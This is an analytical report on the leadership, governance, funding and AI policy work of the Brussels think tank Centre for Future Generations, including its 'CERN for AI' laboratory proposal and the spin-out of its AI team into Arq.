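# Leadership of the Centre for Future Generations, formerly the International Center for Future Generations, in Brussels

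## What is the Centre for Future Generations, and who founded, funds and oversees it?

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) is a non-profit think tank in Brussels that works on how governments, especially European Union institutions, should govern fast-moving technologies. It concentrates on advanced artificial intelligence, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that read or alter brain activity) and climate interventions, mainly proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Software entrepreneur Steven Schuurman and social entrepreneur Laurens de Groot launched it in 2021 as the International Center for Future Generations (ICFG). CFG calls itself a "think-and-do tank". Its staff write research and scenarios, brief officials and then campaign for particular measures.

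As of December 2026, Thomas Lingard is chief executive, under a board that Schuurman chairs. The Centre for Future Generations had nearly 30 experts and fellows in August 2026, down from almost 40 at the end of 2024. Part of its AI work, the existing Advanced AI portfolio, has also moved to a separate foundation, Arq, under Max Reddel, following a board decision in 2026.

### From Rotterdam to Brussels

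*Our Governance Plan 2021-2025* (2023), a short statement of the International Center for Future Generations' (ICFG) aims, structure and finances, gives the fullest account of the organisation's early years. Schuurman and De Groot launched ICFG in March 2021. It became operational in March 2022, when it recruited its first staff and opened an office in Rotterdam. A Belgian non-profit association followed in May 2023, and ICFG opened its Brussels headquarters in September 2023.

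CFG has given different dates for its start. On its page *Our mission*, it says its founders conceived the idea in 2021 and that 2022 was its first year of operation. Rowan Emslie, its chief communications officer, wrote in *Introducing CFG, a brand built for a changing world* that it "got started in late 2023" with a handful of staff. The two accounts are compatible if the earlier one describes the start of the project and the later one the start of the Brussels think tank that publishes regularly. The later date is probably the better one for measuring CFG's output against its age.

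Emslie also announced the present name in the piece. It is undated, but Emslie was writing just after the confirmation of a new College of Commissioners, which heads the EU's executive, and looking ahead to 2025, so the change dates from the last weeks of 2024. The stated reason was simplicity. After testing and workshops, the staff kept "future generations" and dropped "International", and Emslie asked "who can really remember a four letter initialism?" The Dutch foundation behind the think tank kept its registration and tax numbers, so the legal entity stayed the same.

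### The two founders

In its profile *Steven Schuurman*, CFG credits Schuurman with founding two open-source software companies, SpringSource, which VMware bought in 2009, and Elastic, whose shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. He chairs the Dreamery Foundation, a private Dutch charity that was set up in September 2020, six months before ICFG, and became ICFG's first large donor. CFG presents Dreamery's money as part of Schuurman's long history of philanthropy.

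CFG's board profiles are vague about De Groot's earlier career, describing it as one spent "making bold ideas for the greater good happen". He sits on the boards of both of CFG's legal bodies and of Dreamery, where he and Schuurman make the first selection of causes to support.

### Two legal bodies, two boards

The older of the two bodies is a Dutch foundation (*stichting*), which has a board but no members or shareholders. The Dutch tax authority recognises it as a public-benefit organisation (ANBI), so donors can deduct their gifts and the foundation must publish accounts. The younger body is the Belgian association (*vzw*). Under CFG's *Policy Plan 2026-2028* (2025), which the Dutch board approved on 4 November 2025, the association employs staff and carries out activities in Brussels with money donated by the foundation.

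The accounts fit that description. CFG's *Standard form publication requirement*, the filing required for ANBI status, lists €7.12 million in spending by the Dutch foundation for 2025, including €4.77 million in gifts. Most of the gifts presumably went to the Belgian association. The foundation also spent €1.97 million on its own personnel.

Under its own rules, the Dutch board must have an odd number of members, at least three, all with equal votes. The board appoints and dismisses its members. The 2023 and 2025 plans both list three: Schuurman as chair, Cressida Pollock as secretary and Ian Goldin as treasurer. Goldin is a professor who works on technology, development and globalisation, and he advises on the governance of emerging technologies. Pollock has a background in philanthropy and business, and she advises CFG on climate change and sustainable economies. De Groot had joined them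 by July 2026, when CFG's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) listed four directors and said that another would be announced after a formal search. By early December CFG had announced a fifth member, which brought the board back to an odd number. The new member had a 30-year career at the European Commission and the OECD, the intergovernmental body for economic policy.

The enlargement also slightly increased the founders' share of board seats, from one of three to two of five, which CFG does not mention. The outside directors can still outvote them.

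Goldin, Pollock and the newest member have no such majority in the Belgian body, which employs the Brussels staff. Its board has two seats, and none of them holds one personally. The Dutch foundation holds one seat, with Schuurman as its representative, and De Groot holds the other. Goldin, Pollock and the newest member influence the Belgian body through the foundation, which also funds it.

The board appoints the chief executive for an indefinite period and oversees the strategy and programmes that the chief executive and the executive team develop. The chief executive runs daily operations and can alone make commitments of up to €50,000 on the foundation's behalf. Larger commitments require two directors to act together. The limit has not changed since 2023, even though annual spending has more than tripled, and it is low for an organisation of this size because a single senior salary could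 exceed it.

In the 2023 plan, board members were to take the lead in selecting goals and projects, with the managing director following up. In the 2025 plan, the executive instead develops the programmes and the board supervises. The board still makes large structural decisions, and it decided on the Arq spin-out, as CFG explained in *Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The directors have also undertaken to regularly assess risks to CFG's mission, finances and legal compliance from 2026. An advisory board, for which ICFG was still seeking members in 2023, no longer appears in the plan.

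### The money

ICFG started with a pledge from Dreamery of €2 million a year for the first five years, and the 2023 plan named no other donor. CFG's *Funding principles* page adds the Tanka Foundation as a second source of seed money and the Powoki Foundation as a source of general operating support, which is not tied to a single project. Giving Green, which advises climate donors, announced in *Centre for Future Generations* (2025) that its fund planned a grant for the climate interventions programme alone.

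Spending soon exceeded the original pledge. The figures below are for the Dutch foundation and come from two of its filings, Centre for Future Generations (2024) for 2023 and 2024, and a later filing for 2025.

| Year | Income | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | €2.66 million | €1.96 million | +€0.70 million |
| 2024 | €3.73 million | €4.80 million | −€1.07 million |
| 2025 | €5.42 million | €7.12 million | −€1.71 million |

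CFG's annual report gives slightly higher figures for 2025, with spending of €7.28 million and income of €5.58 million. The gap is still about €1.7 million. Perhaps the annual report includes some of the Belgian association's own income and spending, but CFG does not reconcile the two sets of figures.

CFG covered the gap from savings and described this as "a planned use of our continuity reserve", built up from earlier core funding so that activity could grow before new income was certain. The reserve fell from €2.82 million to €464,976 over the year, according to the 2025 filing. This drop of €2.35 million was about €0.65 million more than the year's deficit, and the difference is not explained in the filing. The remaining money would have paid for less than four weeks of work at the 2025 rate. CFG could not have cut much quickly without losing people, since €3.9 million of the year's spending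 went on salaries and contractors.

Dreamery does not appear able to refill the reserve. According to The Dreamery Foundation's policy plan, *Beleidsplan 2026-2028* (2025), it used to receive €5 million a year in base funding and set a fifth of that aside as an endowment. If so, the pledge to ICFG alone was worth half of what remained. Dreamery received no base funding in 2025 because it still held €7.76 million in earmarked reserves at the end of 2024. It expected to have about €5 million to spend in 2026 across all the causes it supports, which is less than CFG alone spent in 2025. This helps explain the modest aims for 2026 in CFG's annual report, which are to find more donors and keep the organisation at its present size.

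### From no government grants to no "primary" government funding

CFG has loosened its funding rules while looking for donors. In a 2023 document, ICFG committed, to protect its independence, to "not accept corporate donations or apply for government grants". The policy plan of November 2025 replaced that document, and CFG now declines only "primary funding from governments or corporations". It also says it wants grants from research agencies and public institutions. CFG does not define "primary" in the plan. On an ordinary reading, a ministry or a company could fund a project, and perhaps a good share of the whole budget, as long as it was not the main source.

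CFG has already received public money through SAFEGEOGOV, a project with the University of Leeds and the OECD on how the world might govern sunlight reflection in the 2030s. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, pays for the project. CFG says it began in June 2025, five months before CFG's board retired the rule against applying for government grants. CFG may have technically complied with the rule if one of its partners applied for the funding.

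CFG correctly lists public institutions among its supporters on its mission page, but in its August 2026 profile it still used the outdated description "entirely philanthropically funded".

The rules are now stricter in one respect, as CFG refuses money from political parties and from groups that exist to further party interests. The 2023 plan had no such restriction.

### How independent is it of its chairman?

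The founders' double role is a bigger concern than government grants. The Dreamery Foundation describes itself as one of CFG's most important donors. Its board has three members: Schuurman, who chairs it, De Groot, and Clavis Family Services, a company that manages the foundation's operations. Grants need majority support, so Schuurman and De Groot can together approve or block any grant, including those to CFG.

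Dreamery also agrees written goals and timelines with the organisations it supports and asks the larger ones for quarterly progress reports. When CFG is the recipient, the same two men sit on both the board that sets the conditions and the one that must meet them. Neither foundation's plan contains a rule on when a director should step aside, though their statutes may contain one.

The two charities' statutory objectives are also almost word for word the same. Both aim to keep the earth liveable for future generations of people and animals, in particular by countering climate change and biodiversity loss and by managing the risks of artificial intelligence and of biological and nuclear technologies. On this evidence, CFG looks more like a project that the donor's own directors built to pursue part of Dreamery's mission than an independent institute that found a sympathetic donor. Dreamery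 also says it believes in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to work out where money does the most good, and the references to existential risk in ICFG's early plan are consistent with that outlook.

CFG discloses on its funding page that Dreamery has backed "pro-climate and pro-European political parties" in the Netherlands, in Germany and at European level, along with youth campaign groups. The ban on party money does not cover this, because Dreamery gives to parties but is not one itself. But CFG lobbies the European institutions as a politically independent body, and a member of the European Parliament from a rival party could reasonably ask whose priorities it represents. CFG deserves credit for publishing the connection, which lets outsiders take it into account, but disclosure does not reduce CFG's dependence on Schuurman's money.

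CFG proposes to diversify its funding. Its policy plan says it would "ultimately like" no single donor to provide a majority of its annual income, but warns that this may take time and sets no deadline. The wording suggests that one donor still supplied more than half in November 2025. If that donor was Dreamery, it must have been paying well above its original pledge, since €2 million would have been little more than a third of CFG's income that year.

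Some facts suggest limits on Schuurman's influence. The outside directors hold three of the five votes on the Dutch board, and nothing in either foundation's plan gives him a personal say over what CFG's researchers publish. Grants like Giving Green's also bring in a donor with no role in governing CFG, though only for the climate programme. How much these limits matter may become clearer soon. CFG says its seed funding covers baseline costs for its first five years, a period that ends in 2026 or 2027, depending on whether one counts from the launch or from the arrival of the first staff.

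## Who has run the organisation and its AI programme?

CFG has had two chief executives on record: Annika Brack, while it was still ICFG, and Thomas Lingard, who took over in March 2025. Max Reddel led the AI programme from 2024 or earlier until early 2026, when he left to run Arq. Luka Ignac then became CFG's interim director of Advanced AI.

CFG seldom announces appointments below chief executive, so some of the dates that follow are only the earliest or latest record of someone in a post.

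| Post | Holder | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Annika Brack | During the ICFG years, exact dates unknown |
| Chief executive | Thomas Lingard | From March 2025 |
| Chief programme officer | Velislava Petrova | By December 2025, until May 2026 |
| Chief communications officer | Rowan Emslie | By 2025, still in post July 2026 |
| Chief finance and operations officer | Britte De Herdt | From March 2026 |
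| Chief impact officer | Lara Natale | From June 2026 |
| Head of Advanced AI, CFG | Max Reddel | By 2024, until early 2026 |
| Interim director of Advanced AI, CFG | Luka Ignac | By May 2026 |
| Head of Arq | Max Reddel | By May 2026 |

### From Brack to Lingard

The best account of Brack's career is *Annika Brack*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate scientific advances and their diplomatic consequences. She worked on energy and climate policy in the German Parliament and as a corporate lobbyist in Berlin and Brussels. She then became a director in the World Economic Forum's regional teams, where her projects included its Europe strategy and Digital Europe initiative. She has degrees from Sciences Po in Paris and the Free University in Berlin.

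GESDA gives no dates for her time at ICFG. She presumably held the post at some point between March 2022, when ICFG recruited its first staff, and late 2024, when it changed its name. *CFG Board appoints Thomas Lingard as CEO* mentions neither her nor anyone who led the organisation after she left and before he started, so CFG may have had an acting head it never named publicly.

Lingard came from Unilever, the consumer goods company, where he was global head of sustainability. According to CFG's profile *Thomas Lingard*, he started there in technology and in 2011 founded the company's global advocacy team, which lobbied on the UN Sustainable Development Goals and for an ambitious deal at the 2015 Paris climate conference. He also spent two years as deputy director of Green Alliance, a British environmental think tank.

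His interest in AI came through climate policy, when the spread of climate misinformation on social media made him worry about the power of digital technologies more generally. In 2021 he joined the first cohort of the University of Cambridge's master's course in AI Ethics and Society. On his appointment to CFG, he argued that new technologies need equally inventive governance, and that every question of governance is fundamentally a question about power. He expected the next decade to determine whose interests advanced technologies serve.

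Both chief executives made their careers in public affairs rather than AI research. That background suits an organisation that campaigns for its own proposals, but it also meant that almost all of CFG's technical knowledge of AI was in the programme that later left.

### What Lingard changed

At ICFG, governance was a separate speciality. ICFG said in *Pawel Swieboda joins ICFG as practice lead for neurotechnology* (2023) that Świeboda, hired to lead its neurotechnology work, would develop the programme with Maria Koomen, its governance lead. Foresight, the practice of working through several possible futures before choosing a policy, also cut across subjects. Tech Policy Press' contributor page *Daan Juijn* lists Juijn as an ICFG foresight analyst covering AI, climate interventions and quantum computing.

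Lingard ended that arrangement in his first year, when CFG moved governance and foresight into four programmes, one for each of its main technologies. Work that fits none of them goes to a new Incubator for time-limited projects. Its first project, Tech & the Planet, is about how Europe can power its AI data centres without locking itself into fossil fuels.

The Incubator is partly a way to raise funds. CFG describes the Incubator's projects as "short term, high impact, fundable", and a donor who will not pay for a think tank's general running costs may well pay for a single project with an end date. This matters because CFG had nearly used up its reserve by the end of 2025. In May 2026, CFG's leadership page also listed Thomas Legge, whose job is to help it deal with philanthropists.

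The executive team has changed too. In December 2025 CFG listed Lingard, Petrova and Emslie as its three executives. Petrova oversaw all the programmes and led the biosecurity work. De Herdt, a business engineer by training, arrived in March 2026 to run finance and operations. Petrova left the executive in May, and CFG's July 2026 report names nobody else as chief programme officer. Natale, who had been leading public affairs, became chief impact officer in June. Only Lingard and Emslie served as executives through the whole period.

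There is no sign of another change in the executive since July. CFG's news page listed none in early December 2026, but this is fairly weak evidence because CFG had not announced the arrivals of De Herdt and Natale or Petrova's departure there either.

### Reddel and his team

Reddel joined in November 2022 as a researcher on advanced AI. CFG announced his promotion in *Announcing – Max Reddel*, an undated notice that is the oldest item on its news page. He had been promoted by 2024, when *Max Reddel* (2024), a speaker page from the European Forum Alpbach conference in Austria, listed him as ICFG's Advanced AI Director.

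CFG names no predecessor in the notice. Reddel may have been the first person to lead the programme, since ICFG had recruited its first staff only eight months before he arrived.

CFG's profile *Max Reddel* lists AI, policy analysis, sociology, philosophy and cognitive science as his fields of study, but does not name his degrees or universities. Before joining CFG, he was "deep uncertainty lead" at the Odyssean Institute, where he worked on how to choose policies when nobody can reliably estimate how likely different outcomes are. Earlier, he ran communications for the Swiss branch of the Giordano Bruno Foundation, on causes including extreme poverty and animal welfare.

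At CFG he set the programme's strategy and oversaw its research. He himself worked on international cooperation on AI, the design of new institutions, geopolitics and compute governance (steering AI development by controlling the chips and data centres it needs). He also sat on the board of the Talos Network, which trains people for AI governance careers in the EU, and contributed forecasts to an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

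CFG's profile of Reddel lists an outside role as an expert member of a coalition on responsible innovation, which advises the European Commission under its Intergenerational Fairness Strategy. In July 2026, after he had left, CFG still listed membership of the coalition among its own affiliations. CFG may have had its own seat or sent someone else, but it does not explain.

CFG's *Advanced AI* page lists eight people in the programme before the split, including Reddel. Alex Petropoulos, Bálint Pataki and Eva Behrens worked on policy, and Aaron Maniam was a senior fellow. Juijn, by then a member of the AI team, covered compute governance. He had studied mathematics and philosophy. He had then worked at a Dutch climate think tank and the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, according to CFG's *Daan Juijn*.

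CFG gives no speciality for the remaining two researchers, Bengüsu Özcan and David Janků, but both co-wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) with Juijn and Reddel. This was a report with the research institute RAND on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Janků was also the lead author of a CFG report on preparing European policy for several AI futures.

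### The move to Arq

CFG announced the spin-out in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home*. The announcement is undated but was online by 11 May 2026. Reddel, Juijn, Janků and Özcan all listed CFG as their affiliation in the RAND report of December 2025, so the move probably took place between those two dates.

The board's stated reason was that preparing for AGI had gone from "a niche concern to a mainstream priority" in the European institutions, and that a field moving that fast deserved its own institution. This is reasonable, but it would also have been a reason to expand the programme inside CFG, and the board does not explain why a separate foundation was better.

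Money may have been part of the reason. CFG had the equivalent of 35 full-time staff over 2025, so a team of eight was a substantial part of the payroll while the reserve was running out. A new foundation could look for donors who care about AI but not neurotechnology or sunlight reflection. CFG mentions none of this in the announcement, and the timing alone does not prove it.

CFG promised that Arq would be "financially and operationally independent". It does not define the phrase, but the natural reading is that Arq raises its own money, employs its own people and takes no instructions from CFG's board. There is some outside support for the claim of operational independence. In May 2026 Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, a job site, listed two jobs at Arq in Brussels, one in events and one in operations. The operations hire would help build Arq's own finance, personnel, compliance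 and IT systems under a director of operations, which suggests that Arq was not simply using CFG's administrative systems.

Arq's financial independence is harder to check because CFG does not say who funds Arq, whether CFG gave it any money to start with, or whether Schuurman or De Groot has a role there. Arq could be financially independent of CFG and still depend on Schuurman's Dreamery Foundation. An advertisement on an effective altruism job site is not evidence of funding from that movement, since the site lists work at many organisations.

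At least three members of the old team went with Reddel. Juijn became Arq's director of research and Petropoulos its chief of staff, according to the scenario project Europe 2031's *About* (2026). Janků, the lead author of the preparedness report, was at Arq by 2 June, when he was due to present the report at an evening event in Brussels. Brussels AGI Collective's notice for the event, *Future-Proofing Europe*, still described the report as "a new report by the Centre for Future Generations".

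It is less clear whether the other four joined Arq, stayed at CFG or went elsewhere. Europe 2031 thanks Pataki for his political and institutional knowledge but does not name his employer. Özcan, Behrens and Maniam are not listed as authors or thanked in the paper.

### Europe 2031

The most prominent publication connected with Arq so far is *Europe 2031*, a story of about 18,000 words published on 11 June 2026, in which Europe fails to take AI seriously and loses control of its future. Juijn and Petropoulos wrote it with five other researchers and investors, and the science writer Tom Chivers turned their scenario into a narrative. All of them took part in a personal capacity. Arq backed the project by paying for things like the website and professional translation, but did not formally adopt its conclusions. *Europe 2031* took no money from the AI industry, though that assurance does not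 extend to Arq's budget as a whole.

The plot follows a Commission official who cannot get her superiors to listen and a European who builds a successful start-up in Silicon Valley. Europe begins about 16 gigawatts behind the United States in data centre capacity and ends more than 200 behind. Europe then gives up control of ASML, the Dutch company whose machines the most advanced chips depend on, because Washington threatens to cut off Europe's access to computing power if it refuses.

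The authors propose public and private investment on a scale that Europe has never attempted in peacetime, an alliance of middle powers that includes Britain, Canada and Japan, and labour laws closer to Denmark's, with easier dismissal and more generous unemployment benefits. They would also let the big American cloud companies build data centres in Europe in return for guarantees of access and sovereignty.

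In an interview for Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* (2026), Juijn conceded that European-owned centres running on sustainable power would be better, but he thought they were no longer feasible. He said Europe should assume that "by default, we have lost that competition" over today's leading language models. He still supports ambitious European research into other kinds of AI, as long as Europe does not bet everything on it. He is less enthusiastic about large research projects than one might expect from a member of the team that had campaigned at CFG for a publicly funded European AI laboratory.

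Schaefer (2026) reported in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive* that the scenario had a mixed reception. Nicole Lemke of the think tank Interface agreed that Europeans had been too quick to dismiss competition at the frontier. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that copying the American model would have consequences for safety. He also thought the scenario ignored European successes such as the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe warned that partnerships with American companies would give Europe "a false sense of security". Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute thought the scenario unfairly portrayed Commission officials as ignorant.

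On the data centres, Juijn answered that few European companies can build them at scale, and that in the worst case Europe could cut the power to a centre on its own soil. That is true, but it gives Europe only weak control, because in the scenario it is desperately short of computing power and switching off the American centres would make the shortage worse.

Two days after the story was published, according to Schaefer, the US government demanded that Anthropic block people outside the United States, and non-citizens inside it, from using its latest Fable model. The authors had not expected Europe to lose access to a leading model until 2029.

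Uuk's complaint about safety is partly about emphasis. The authors believe there is a serious chance that advanced AI goes badly wrong, and that the worst cases include human extinction. They deliberately left most of this out of the story because they thought a weak Europe could do nothing about such risks. But they explained this in a list of frequently asked questions, where many readers of the story will have missed it.

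### Ignac and what remains at CFG

Luka Ignac was interim director of Advanced AI at CFG by May 2026. He comes from Zagreb, has degrees from Georgetown and DePauw universities, and has worked in government, business and the non-profit sector. CFG says in its profile *Luka Ignac* that he focuses on how advanced AI and global politics affect EU governance, security and defence. He follows legislation, briefs decision-makers, builds coalitions, and often comments on transatlantic relations for broadcasters such as CNBC and Euronews. CFG mentions no technical training or AI research, so the programme under him looks closer to foreign policy than the one Reddel built.

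CFG had not announced a permanent head by early December 2026. It never announced Ignac's appointment on its news page, so it could have filled the permanent post without announcing it there.

It is also uncertain how much of a programme he has to direct. CFG's annual report, with an introduction that Lingard signed in July 2026, still lists Advanced AI as one of the four programmes and credits "our Advanced AI team" with the work of 2025. It does not mention Arq. Although the report covers 2025, it includes an office move in January 2026 and the executive changes of March, May and June. The AI team's departure mattered more than any of these, but a donor who relied on the report would not learn of it.

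The two statements can both be accurate. The board spun out the "current" portfolio, and CFG said at the time that it would continue working on AI, which leaves it free to build a new programme under the old name. The questions CFG asks in the report may indicate what that programme will cover. They include how much an AI system should decide for itself, in matters from welfare claims to military targeting, and who should keep that delegation in check. These questions fit Ignac's interest in defence and Lingard's interest in power. But CFG does not say how many people now work on them, what their budget is, or how it will divide the subject with Arq, whose staff are approaching the same officials in Brussels.

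## What has it proposed for a European AI laboratory?

CFG's best-known AI proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the particle physics centre near Geneva. It would be a publicly controlled European laboratory that works on making powerful general-purpose AI trustworthy. CFG estimated that it would cost €30–35 billion over its first three years. The European Commission has so far built something much smaller, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a virtual institute that connects existing research centres. Its pilot has a budget of €107 million.

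Reddel's team argued for the laboratory in a September 2024 report, when the organisation was still called ICFG. A detailed blueprint followed in January 2025.

### The problem

In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues begin with Europe's shortage of computing power. The EU's eight public supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips between them, most of an older generation, while Microsoft was reportedly aiming for 1.8 million by the end of 2024. They call this roughly a hundredfold gap. The chip counts differ by a factor of about 56, so the age of the European chips presumably accounts for the rest.

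They feared American suppliers could raise their prices or cut Europe off. The fear of being cut off looked more reasonable after the US government's order on Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026.

Their other concern was that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, and that companies racing to release products have little reason to find out. Most of these companies copy one another's methods, so if those methods cannot produce trustworthy systems, they will probably all fail. The team also did not think the AI Act could solve the problem alone, because work on it began in 2020, some of its requirements were due to apply only in 2027, and a developer that stays out of the European market can ignore it even if its models do harm in Europe.

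In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki made the same case more optimistically to a wider audience. They wrote that a European institute could win "a multi-trillion euro market share" and "swiftly leapfrog industry leaders" because the leading companies invest far more in capability than in safety. However, the 2024 report's forecasts cover the whole AI market, so Europe would have to win a large part of it to earn trillions.

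### What the laboratory would study

Because a single large laboratory could commit Europe to one technical path, Juijn and colleagues propose running three to ten research programmes in parallel, on approaches that companies neglect. Their examples include systems with a mathematical proof that they will stay within set limits, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

This is a good answer, but the Centre's plans for computing power conflict with it. The Centre wants the laboratory to have enough chips to compete with the leading companies, and also to train large models of the current kind, partly for revenue and partly to gain experience. A laboratory that had just spent billions on a cluster would find it hard not to use most of it to train those models.

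CFG's blueprint, *Building CERN for AI* (2025), divides the laboratory's research into four areas: foundational science, scaling up promising methods, applications such as managing power grids, and hardware. CFG wants the laboratory to make "big bets" and would be satisfied if about one programme in ten met its goal. It would also reserve at least 25% of computing and staff spending for foundational science, because work with quicker results might otherwise crowd it out.

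That minimum is the main protection for safety research against the laboratory's commercial aims, and it is fairly low. Some of the work on scaling would also concern trustworthiness, but most of the money could still go to building and applying models, in an institution that CFG expects to improve Europe's competitiveness "from day one". Adding another frontier developer could also intensify the race that CFG complains about. CFG replies that a public laboratory would answer to governments rather than shareholders, and that its high standards could start a "race to the top". But those governments would have their own reasons to hurry, since they would have funded the laboratory partly to catch up with the United States.

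### How it would work

CFG borrowed the basic structure from ARPA (now DARPA), the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had recommended the model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness.

A prospective programme director would apply through an open call or in a field chosen by the laboratory. The candidate would then have three months to refine a plan, including its budget, measures of success and review points, and defend it before the leadership and outside experts. Successful candidates would have wide freedom to award grants, set challenges and choose partners. Outside reviewers would check progress at the agreed points, and every programme would end after five to seven years.

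Most programmes would pay for work at universities and companies across Europe. Sensitive research would stay in-house, as would projects that need a stable team, such as training a very large model. Many countries can host the outside programmes and data centres, which also eases the political problem that only one city can host the central hub.

CFG commissioned The Good Lobby, a non-profit, to compare six existing models for the laboratory's legal form. The comparison recommended a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body for public-private research partnerships. It can take public and private money, sell products, admit countries outside the EU and set its own pay. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking responsible for the EU's supercomputers, started work just ten months after its formal proposal, whereas a new treaty organisation like the original CERN would take years.

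EuroHPC is also a warning about recruitment. The EU's auditors found that it had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. CFG's laboratory would need 3,000. CFG blames unclear governance and self-imposed hiring restrictions, and says the laboratory must avoid both. But EuroHPC also blamed a shortage of specialists, which better rules would not fix.

The founding members would be the EU and European Economic Area countries, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work. A board of national political representatives would set the strategy and approve the safety rules, with advice from two independent expert boards, but would leave daily decisions to the laboratory's leadership. Companies could advise the laboratory but not control it. CFG prefers politicians to scientists on the main board because it expects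 governments to interfere anyway, and it would rather they did so openly than through "backdoor influence". It would limit the politicians' say over individual programmes because they might favour projects that help their own countries' industries.

### Safeguards for dangerous research

The laboratory would have two security tiers, which Juijn and colleagues based on a five-level scale from RAND. Open research would need only level 1 or 2. Models that exceeded set risk thresholds, and work such as automated cyber defence, would need level 3 or 4. A special unit in the upper tier would collect reports of AI dangers and warn the relevant authorities.

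The team was stricter with companies than with its own proposal. It criticised Google DeepMind for admitting that its security could not stop states from stealing its models. Yet the team's immediate priority for protecting the laboratory's models was RAND's security level 3, which is designed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. The team said the laboratory might later need level 5, the only level meant to withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. Since a main purpose of the laboratory is to make Europe less dependent on other powers, the team should probably have started with level 5.

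The blueprint added rules for releasing models. The laboratory would begin by publishing its models openly. If a model became too dangerous to publish, vetted companies could license it, and for the most dangerous models the laboratory would keep the files and sell only access. A separate plan would specify in advance which new capabilities should trigger stronger oversight of the laboratory, so that its members would not have to invent the rules in a crisis.

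### What it would cost

Juijn and colleagues wanted about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which each combine two AI chips, on no more than five campuses. They thought this would make Europe competitive with the leading companies by 2026, although Google alone had already ordered 400,000.

The centre gave enough detail for a reader to redo its calculations. For energy, it assumed 470 megawatts of equipment running at 80% of capacity, with another 25% for cooling and similar needs. That averages 470 megawatts, or about 12.4 billion kilowatt-hours over three years. At €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost €0.86 billion, well below the centre's figure of €1.5 billion.

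| Three-year cost | Assumptions | CFG's figure | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superchips | 200,000 at €65,000 each | €13 billion | €13.00 billion |
| Connections between chips | 28% plus 15% of the chip price | €5 billion | €5.59 billion |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €14 million per megawatt | €6.5 billion | €6.58 billion |
| Energy | As above | €1.5 billion | €0.86 billion |
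| Staff | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year | €4.5 billion | €4.50 billion |
| Other operations | Single estimate | €1 billion | €1.00 billion |
| **Total** | | **€31.5 billion** | **€31.53 billion** |

The energy figure is too high and the connections figure is too low by almost the same amount, so the total is still about right. But that total covers only three years, and the blueprint puts the average life of an AI chip at four. The laboratory would soon afterwards have to replace much of its most expensive equipment.

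The laboratory would cost about three quarters as much per year as Horizon Europe, the EU's entire research programme. Pataki and Reddel answered the cost objection in October 2024 by warning that without large improvements in AI, Europe could miss the next technology boom as it had missed the last. The 2024 report also argues that a large investment is the cautious choice, because a small one would produce inferior models that nobody used. The graph illustrating this argument uses invented numbers, so it is not evidence for it. The team said that if the laboratory failed, it could rent out its chips. That would recover some of the money, but the chips would lose value quickly.

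One could also object that the sum is too small, since Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone. CFG responded in the blueprint that the Chinese company DeepSeek had succeeded with relatively few resources. Later in 2025, CFG argued nearly the opposite, writing that DeepSeek had still needed infrastructure on a scale "comparable to Western labs".

Most of the money would come from the EU, member governments and companies that committed funds at the start. Licences, spare computing capacity and industry-funded programmes would add more. In 2024 the team thought the existing EU budget could not realistically cover the whole sum and suggested joint borrowing, as the EU had done during the COVID-19 pandemic. The hardest part of the proposal is therefore persuading governments to borrow jointly for a laboratory where perhaps nine in ten programmes will miss their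 goals.

### The ARIA project

CFG has also won public money to study how to govern such an organisation. The British research funder ARIA, on its page *Safeguarded AI*, lists a CFG project under Petropoulos on "AI-enabled Governance Models for Advanced AI R&D Organisations". It is one of six projects meant to connect the programme's technical work to law, ethics and governance. The £59 million programme aims to develop safety standards for very powerful AI.

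The project's subject is close to an idea in the blueprint, where CFG speculated that AI tools might let outsiders oversee an organisation without seeing its secrets. ARIA does not state the size of the grant or report any results. Petropoulos has since moved to Arq, and it is unclear whether CFG or Arq now runs the project.

The grant shows that an outside funder took CFG's work on governance seriously, but ARIA and CFG already had links. CFG had praised ARIA's structure in the blueprint and cited Safeguarded AI as an example of suitable research, and a specialist from that programme had commented on the text. ARIA opened the call for proposals in October 2024 and names no partner on CFG's project, so CFG itself presumably applied while its own rules still barred it from seeking government grants.

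### RAISE and the "trilemma"

CFG saw RAISE as a chance to get at least the research half of its laboratory. In its 2025 *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI in science*, it asked the Commission for a central hub, where leading researchers would work together, and a distributed network of ARPA-style programmes. It also said RAISE should be independent of the Commission, perhaps as a Joint Undertaking, so that it could pay competitive salaries.

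CFG dropped its request for a separate cluster of 200,000 superchips. It proposed that RAISE become the main user of the public share of computing power in the EU's planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres, and rent capacity until the gigafactories were ready. The change was sensible because it removed most of the cost and avoided duplicating planned EU infrastructure.

The Commission published its strategy on 8 October 2025 and chose a network without the hub. CFG responded the next day with a press release, *The RAISE trilemma*, in which it argued that the EU must choose between three roles for RAISE: giving academics more computing power, driving innovation as ARPA does, or running a true frontier laboratory with its own staff. Reddel warned that spreading the money across all three could undercut each of them. CFG admitted that the third option would need much more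 money, much sooner, than the EU's next long-term budget could provide.

The criticism is fair for a small budget, but CFG itself had called for combining the second and third roles a few months earlier. A laboratory with €30 billion might manage both, but RAISE probably has too little money to do either on the scale CFG had in mind.

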